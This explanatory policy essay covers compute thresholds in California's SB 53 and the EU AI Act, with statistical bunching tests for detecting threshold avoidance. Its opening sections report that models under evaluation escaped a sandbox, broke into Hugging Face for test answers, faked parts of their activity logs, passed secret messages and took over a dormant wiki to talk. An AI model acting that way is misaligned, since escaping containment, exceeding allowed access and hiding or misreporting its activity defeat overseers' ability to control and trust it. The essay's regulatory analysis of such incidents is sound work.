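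An incident in July 2026 tested these rules, but its lesson about thresholds is easy to misread. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

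SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later added that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Both statements were about the kind of incident, and neither official mentioned compute or revenue.

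Arnold and Llerena count four categories in the definition of an incident. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

California's AI law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI's was designed to elicit hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased risk the hardest condition to meet, because the incident injured nobody and did limited financial damage. In July they were also unsure whether the models had deceived anyone. The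 case for deception is stronger now than when Snow testified, because in late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

Anthropic's McCandlish suggested that the compute threshold could also have been decisive. If the unreleased model used less than 10^26 operations, it was not a "frontier model" under SB 53, and its behaviour could not have been a critical safety incident. But the state did not give this additional reason. OpenAI also seems to regard itself as covered. When a watchdog group accused it in February of breaking SB 53 with an earlier model, it replied that it was confident it had complied, according to Fortune (2026).

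Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Both bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations, so any difference in coverage would have come from their duties and definitions. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 while keeping the present definition of an incident would not have produced a report.

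Most of the proposals that followed also target the duties. OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he had vetoed.

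### The European rules and an unreleased model

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) write in the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same break-in was reportable in Europe, but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the break-in.

Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep reaches the opposite conclusion in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, relying on two provisions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. The model that did most of the work was unreleased, and the test was internal.

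Küsters's reading fits the unreleased model best. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, its part in the attack gives the Commission firmer ground than a breach by unreleased models alone would. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawmakers and lawyers disagree about whether a model that escapes a closed test and attacks a real company falls under that exclusion, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). A second Lawfare article, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly.

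If the Commission decides that the duties begin only at release, a developer far above 10^25 FLOP can postpone them by keeping a model in-house, where it may be most valuable as a tool for the developer's own research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls this kind of lawful behaviour "avoision", which the Act may permit even though the outcome runs against its purpose. Neither rebuttal nor designation would help, since both concern how powerful a model is, not whether it is on the market.

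The AI Act also leaves unclear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki to exchange messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. It filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, according to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

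### Who can move the threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a *delegated act*, a measure that amends details of a law without a new legislative vote. The Commission consults national experts and adopts the act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months.

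California has no equivalent. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's early choices, including which companies to cover, to shape its management of AI risk for years. That is a reason to take the first review seriously, even though it isn't binding.

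Falling chip prices are a reason to raise a fixed threshold, though a threshold can also go out of date in a way that calls for lowering it. Cheaper chips bring smaller companies within reach of the threshold. If the price of computing halved, a run at the European threshold would cost $7 million instead of $14 million, and the same $2 million in duties would lead developers to give up runs of up to 1.85 times the threshold, compared with 1.58 times today. By the earlier formula, a developer that used to want 0.7T would want 1.4T at the lower price, and would have to choose for the first time whether to stay below the threshold.

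Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If methods improved threefold every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need fewer than 10^25 in just over two years. Article 51(3) lists both hardware and algorithmic efficiency as reasons for an amendment, but does not specify which should take priority when they conflict.

### What developers do when they expect a change

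Suppose the $2 million in duties falls evenly over the two years a model is in use, and developers know that the threshold will double in a year, freeing models below the new line from the remaining duties. Crossing the current threshold then costs only $1 million, so developers give up runs of up to 1.21T instead of 1.30T. They could also postpone a run until the change, but at the earlier figure of $2 million in lost profit a week, the delay would cost more than the duties after a few days.

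An expected cut can have the same effect. If the threshold will halve in a year and the new threshold will apply to existing models, a developer that trims its run to T saves only one year of duties, again $1 million. If older models stay exempt, it keeps the full saving, and developers that want runs between half of T and T have a reason to finish before the cut. The EU similarly gave models already on the market before 2 August 2025 a transitional period when its rules took effect.

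An expected change in the threshold therefore weakens the incentive to stay below it only if coverage follows the current threshold. Developers must also believe the change will happen. Few will alter their plans because of a California recommendation that may never become law, whereas a delegated act gives them at least some months of reliable notice. Regular updates do not remove bunching by themselves, as Colombia's yearly purchasing thresholds showed.

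### The case for a plain number

Exceptions, designations and updates all reduce the certainty that a plain threshold gives a developer before training. If the chance of designation is 30%, every developer just below the threshold has to allow for an expected $600,000 in duties, although most will never owe them. Designation also puts part of the burden on companies that were not trying to avoid the duties.

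Arnold and Llerena make a related objection to California's definition of an incident. They argue that officials cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk to the public rose, without the information that an incident report is meant to provide. They would ask for light reports on a wider range of events and keep the narrow categories for heavier disclosures. The objection also applies to designation, which requires the Commission to judge a model's capabilities before its developer has any duty to evaluate them in depth.

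Newsom objected that a plain numerical threshold could cover too little. In his 2024 veto message, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track danger better than compute does, but if it depended on what rivals' models can do, developers would struggle to plan around it, because they could fall in or out of it without changing anything.

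The Commission could probably manage the rebuttals. If 15 new models a year fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, as estimated earlier, and developers contest the presumption for a third of them, it would review five rebuttals a year, and the developers would do most of the work. Finding models to designate is harder. At least another 15 a year would fall between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, probably many more, and their developers have no reason to draw attention to themselves. A revenue test is the easiest to administer because companies already keep audited accounts.

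A regulator could keep most of the certainty by making designation apply only from the date of the decision, giving developers some months to comply, and letting them ask for a ruling before they start training. But a longer grace period increases what a developer can gain by stopping at 0.99T, since much of a model's commercial life may pass before the duties begin.

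## Testing whether activity is clustering below a compute threshold

The earlier formula predicts who would avoid a threshold. Once a compute tier is in force, its regulator can also check the records for avoidance.

### The standard procedure

Most studies of bunching follow a similar procedure, which Development Impact's *Ready, Set, Bunch!*, a guide on a World Bank blog, explains for beginners. Adapted to compute, the steps are:

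1. Divide the sizes into bins of equal width on a logarithmic scale, with the threshold on the edge between two bins. A bin 0.05 wide in powers of ten covers a 12% range of sizes wherever it lies.
2. Set aside a window around the threshold, wide enough to include both the sizes that avoiders leave and the sizes they move to.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts in the remaining bins. The curve's values inside the window are the estimated counterfactual distribution.
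4. Below the threshold, subtract the curve from the actual count to get the excess mass. Above it, subtract the actual count from the curve to get the *missing mass*.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with slightly different counts. The usual way is to take the differences between the curve and the actual counts, draw from them at random, and add them back to the curve. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

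The method assumes that the threshold moves people in one direction and only within the window, and that the distribution is otherwise smooth enough to predict the inner bins from the outer ones. Development Impact calls the second assumption the stronger one.

The analyst also has to choose the window and the shape of the curve, so a careful study tries many combinations. In the Colombian procurement data, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño tried 80, and their estimate of 49,631 excess purchases ranged from 42,447 to 58,917. The method of resampling mattered more. They resampled the records rather than the curve's errors. The standard error was 2,076 when they drew whole public bodies at random, and about 10,000 when they drew groups of bodies that shared a threshold in the same year and so might share budgeting habits. A cloud regulator should likewise resample whole companies, because one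 company's reservations tend to resemble each other.

### Seventy cloud customers and five models

Suppose a large cloud provider applies the sample schedule's identity check to customers that reserve at least 320 connected chips. The two bins below the threshold run from 254 to 320 chips. The curve predicts 40 customers in those bins, but the provider finds 70.

The excess is 30 customers. Each bin should hold about 20, so the excess equals 1.5 bins, or 0.075 on the logarithmic scale. That corresponds to a factor of 10^0.075, or about 1.19. A cluster this large would form if every customer that wanted between 320 and about 380 chips (up to 19% more than 320) had moved below the threshold.

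By the earlier formula, a customer that gives up that much must expect crossing to cost about $23,000, compared with the $1,000 the sample schedule assumed for the check. The regulator would have to find out whether the check takes longer than intended or whether some customers have something to hide.

If resampling gives a range of 12 to 48 for the excess, the customer who moved furthest had wanted between 7% and 32% more compute than the threshold. If the four bins above the threshold should hold 80 customers but hold only 52, the 28 missing customers nearly match the excess of 30, so most of the excess customers probably cut their compute from just above the threshold.

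A register of AI models contains far fewer observations. At the earlier rate of 15 new models a year in each tenfold band, the two bins below a threshold should gain 1.5 models a year, or three in two years. If the register showed five, that would be no evidence of bunching, because chance alone would produce five or more about 18% of the time.

It is not evidence against bunching either. The earlier estimate was that a $2 million compliance cost would lead developers to shrink about one model a year at the American threshold. That would add two models in two years, for a total of exactly five. It would take more than a decade of register data to have a good chance of detecting avoidance on that scale. At the European threshold, the same cost would affect about three models a year, so the register would show about nine models instead of three, and two years of data might be enough.

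Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, shows that the usual confidence intervals are unreliable when counts are this small. If no bunchers appear, the estimate and its standard error are both zero, so the interval rules out any response. When a rule should produce one buncher on average, this happens 37% of the time, so a nominal 95% interval can be right at most 63% of the time. Huang studies kinks, but small counts cause the same problem at a notch. His remedy is to use exact probabilities for the counts. For a count of five models, an exact 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, which includes three.

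### What creates or hides a cluster

Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, describes two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve, which is typically 20% to 60%. The other multiplies the number of parameters active at each step by the number of *tokens* (the pieces of text a model reads in training) and then by six. Each active parameter requires about six operations per token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameters should change.

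The second method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, an error of 6%, or half a bin. But the two methods can disagree by a factor of two, which is six bins. If ten developers all stopped at 0.98 × 10^25, the estimates of their training compute in a register could fall across a dozen bins on both sides of the threshold. So finding no cluster in the register is weak evidence that nobody is avoiding the threshold.

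People choose round numbers and standard sizes even when no rule rewards them. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that wages cluster heavily at round numbers in administrative data, where rounded survey answers cannot be the cause. Developers tend to use chips in powers of two, such as the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3 and the 16,384 that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

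In the cloud example, 256 chips falls in the lower of the two bins below the threshold, so some of the 30 extra customers may have wanted a standard size. The next standard size, 512, lies just outside the window, and a spike there would push the fitted curve up. The provider can estimate the effect of standard sizes by checking how many more customers choose 128, 512 and 1,024 chips than nearby sizes. If a standard size attracts 15 extra customers, half of the excess remains and the 19% falls to 9%. A regulator can make the test easier by keeping thresholds away from standard sizes.

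Colombian purchases valued at exactly the limit suggest that the threshold itself can become a popular number. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño estimate that this accounts for about a tenth of the clustering they found.

If the largest training runs grow 4.6-fold a year, they move up by 13 bins a year. Several developers with similar budgets and the same generation of chips may train models of about 10^25 FLOP in the same year for reasons unrelated to the law. Pooling several years of data mixes distributions with different centres. Kumar and Manning found no standard statistical distribution that clearly fitted past model sizes, and they left out the latest year because the database was probably still missing some of its models. A regulator can reduce the mixing by comparing models from the same year, but this leaves even fewer models to compare.

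A customer can avoid the threshold by splitting its order among providers. For example, one that wants 960 chips can rent 240 from each of four. All four rentals lie below the window, so they add nothing to the cluster, and they raise the curve that predicts how many customers should be in the window. The only trace is one missing customer far above the threshold, which no bunching test would detect. To find splitting, a regulator has to match accounts that share an owner, a payment source, or start and end dates.

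### What the size of a cluster can show

Economists disagree about how much a cluster reveals beyond the fact that some people responded. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that the size of a cluster alone shows nothing about how strongly people responded. A large cluster may mean that people moved a long way to reach the threshold, or that many would have been close to it anyway.

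The 19% in the cloud example depends on the assumption that each bin just above the threshold would have held 20 customers without the rule. Nobody can observe that number, because the rule has moved some customers below the threshold. If each bin would have held only 10, the 30 customers who moved must have come from three bins. Some of them would then have used 41% more chips than the threshold, and the implied compliance cost is about $100,000. If each bin would have held 40, they would have used at most 9% more, and the implied cost is under $6,000.

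Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2022), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, agree about kinks but are more hopeful about notches, because the upper end of the empty range above a notch shows how far people were willing to move. This should help with compute tiers, whose duties usually begin all at once. Blomquist and colleagues accept the result but stress that it depends on the assumed form of people's preferences. The range above a notch is also rarely empty in real data. If some cloud customers with 320 to 380 chips ignore the threshold, the gap has no clear upper end.

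For kinks, Bertanha and colleagues limit how steeply the hidden part of the distribution can rise or fall, then calculate the range of responses that fits the data. In their example, the US Earned Income Tax Credit, the usual method implies that married self-employed people's reported income rises by 0.77% when the share of each extra dollar they keep rises by 1%. Under a conservative limit on steepness, the response could be as low as 0.48%. By one standard formula, the best top tax rate is 37% if the response is 0.77% and 48% if it is 0.48%.

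Goff criticises the fitted polynomial because its value near the threshold may depend almost entirely on sizes far away from it. He lets people differ in how strongly they respond and estimates a range for their average response. His main assumption is that the number of people at each size doesn't fall too fast compared with the number at larger sizes, or rise too fast compared with the number at smaller ones. He tested this assumption on data from 27 published bunching studies and found that it usually held. Most of the exceptions involved choices not measured in money. Compute isn't measured in money either, though it closely follows spending.

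The dispute matters little to a regulator that only wants to know whether anyone is avoiding a tier, since all three accept a cluster as evidence of some response if sizes would otherwise have been smoothly distributed. But a regulator that wants to estimate the cost of the duties it imposes, or predict the effect of doubling the threshold, should publish a range, as in the example, or find a better comparison than a fitted curve.

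### Better comparisons

The simplest alternative is to count the customers in the same size range before and after a threshold takes effect. If the provider had 42 customers between 254 and 320 chips a year before anyone proposed the tier, and has 70 now, standard sizes cannot explain the difference. The earlier count has to predate the announcement, because customers may start adjusting once they hear of the plan. The provider also has to correct for general growth, which it can estimate from customers far from the threshold.

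A threshold that moves allows a stronger test, as the yearly changes in Colombia did. If the threshold stays fixed, the provider can repeat the whole procedure at sizes where no requirement changes, such as 200 or 700 chips. If it finds an excess of 25 customers there, an excess of 30 at the real threshold is weak evidence of clustering.

Different places can also have different thresholds. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show in a working paper that comparing people who face different rules can reveal how strongly they respond, provided the people are otherwise alike. In Colombia, where small-purchase thresholds differ across five budget bands, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño checked each band for clustering at all five thresholds. The excess averaged 32 times the count expected in a single bin at a band's own threshold, and was about −1 times that count at the other bands' thresholds.

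The comparison group could include only bodies with a higher threshold, because a lower threshold leaves a gap above it that would have distorted the count. So a regulator in a country with a tier at 320 chips could use a country with no tier, or with one at 3,200, as a comparison, but not a country with one at 250. The comparison works less well for AI models because developers usually sell the same model in many countries, so a model kept below 10^25 FLOP for Europe is also below 10^25 in the United States.

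A regulator can also follow the same customers over time. The Finnish payroll tax showed that a long-lived threshold can reduce the number of firms at every larger size, which lowers the fitted curve. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, avoids this problem by comparing growth instead of size. Growth of 10% to 20% in a year would leave a customer that started at 100 chips far below the threshold but bring one that started at 290 up to it. If customers that started near 290 grow less than the pattern among the others predicts, the threshold is probably holding them back.

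Marx applied the method to American charities, which could file a simpler report if they took in less than $100,000 a year. About 40% of the charities approaching that limit would have crossed it within a year without the threshold, which lowered that share by 5.3 percentage points. Twelve years later, they were still 1.4 points less likely to be above it. The standard method overstated the average cut in reported income, giving $753 instead of $403.

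Of the charities that should have ended up just above the limit, 2.6% stayed below it and 8% dropped out of the data, most likely because they filed late or not at all. The equivalent for a cloud provider is a customer that closes its account as it nears 320 chips, which a test that looks only at current customers would miss.

### Checking the declared numbers

All of these tests fail if developers can declare any amount of compute they like. Erben and colleagues distinguish declaring too little compute from not declaring a run at all.

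For a declared run, a regulator can ask for compute estimates from both the hardware and the parameters and compare them. It could add a third from the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a tenfold mismatch as evidence of non-compliance. This check can catch large understatements, but a developer usually needs only a small one to avoid a threshold. Since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer that used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and declared 0.95 × 10^25 would probably escape notice.

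The way the two estimates are combined can also change whether a run falls above or below a threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the smaller number. If one method gives 0.8 × 10^25 and the other 1.3 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 0.99 × 10^25, just below the European threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, just above it.

Cloud providers can supply an independent check, because their billing records show how many connected chips a customer had and for how long. The regulator can use these records to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. A developer that had only 1,200 H100s for three months cannot have reached 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even at full speed, though it could have in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. The check works less well if the developer owns its data centres or spreads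 its work across several providers. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary cooperation.

To find undeclared training runs, a regulator first needs to know who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest having cloud providers identify their largest customers, and mapping large clusters from public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. Few companies have enough chips for a run above 10^25 FLOP, so the mapping is easier, but it shows only which companies could have trained such a model. Employees may know whether their company did, and EU law already protects those who report breaches of the AI Act.

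Another suggestion is to infer compute from a model's test scores, since larger runs generally score better. That inference looks weaker after Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models used less than 10^26 operations. A high score might come from a hidden run or a better method.

### What to record from the start

A regulator can't go back and collect data from before a threshold existed, so it should decide what to record before announcing one. The tests above need the following:

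- *Exact sizes on both sides of the threshold.* A register that lists only the models above the threshold cannot show a cluster below it. The AI Act helps here, because developers of general-purpose models must document their training compute even below 10^25 FLOP and give it to the AI Office on request. For cloud customers, the record should start at about a tenth of the threshold.
- *The inputs as well as the total.* These are the number and type of chips, the training time, the share of peak speed achieved, the active parameters and the tokens. Averages for the whole cluster are enough. With 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes, and logs for each chip would be unmanageable.
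- *Each stage separately.* Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate reusable synthetic data, while the Commission counts it. If the register lists pre-training, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and synthetic data separately, a regulator can apply either definition to every model and compare years even if the law changes.
- *The planned total and the final one.* Erben and colleagues would have developers notify the regulator when they commit chips to a run, which is days to two weeks before it starts. If many runs have a planned total just below the threshold and a final one above it, the plans were probably not honest.
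- *Identity and history.* A permanent number for each customer and its parent company lets the regulator follow growth, match split accounts and notice who leaves.

The regulator should also choose and publish the bins, the window and the curve before it sees the data. With 80 reasonable combinations, an official who wants to find a cluster, or a company that wants to deny one, could probably pick a combination that gives the desired answer.
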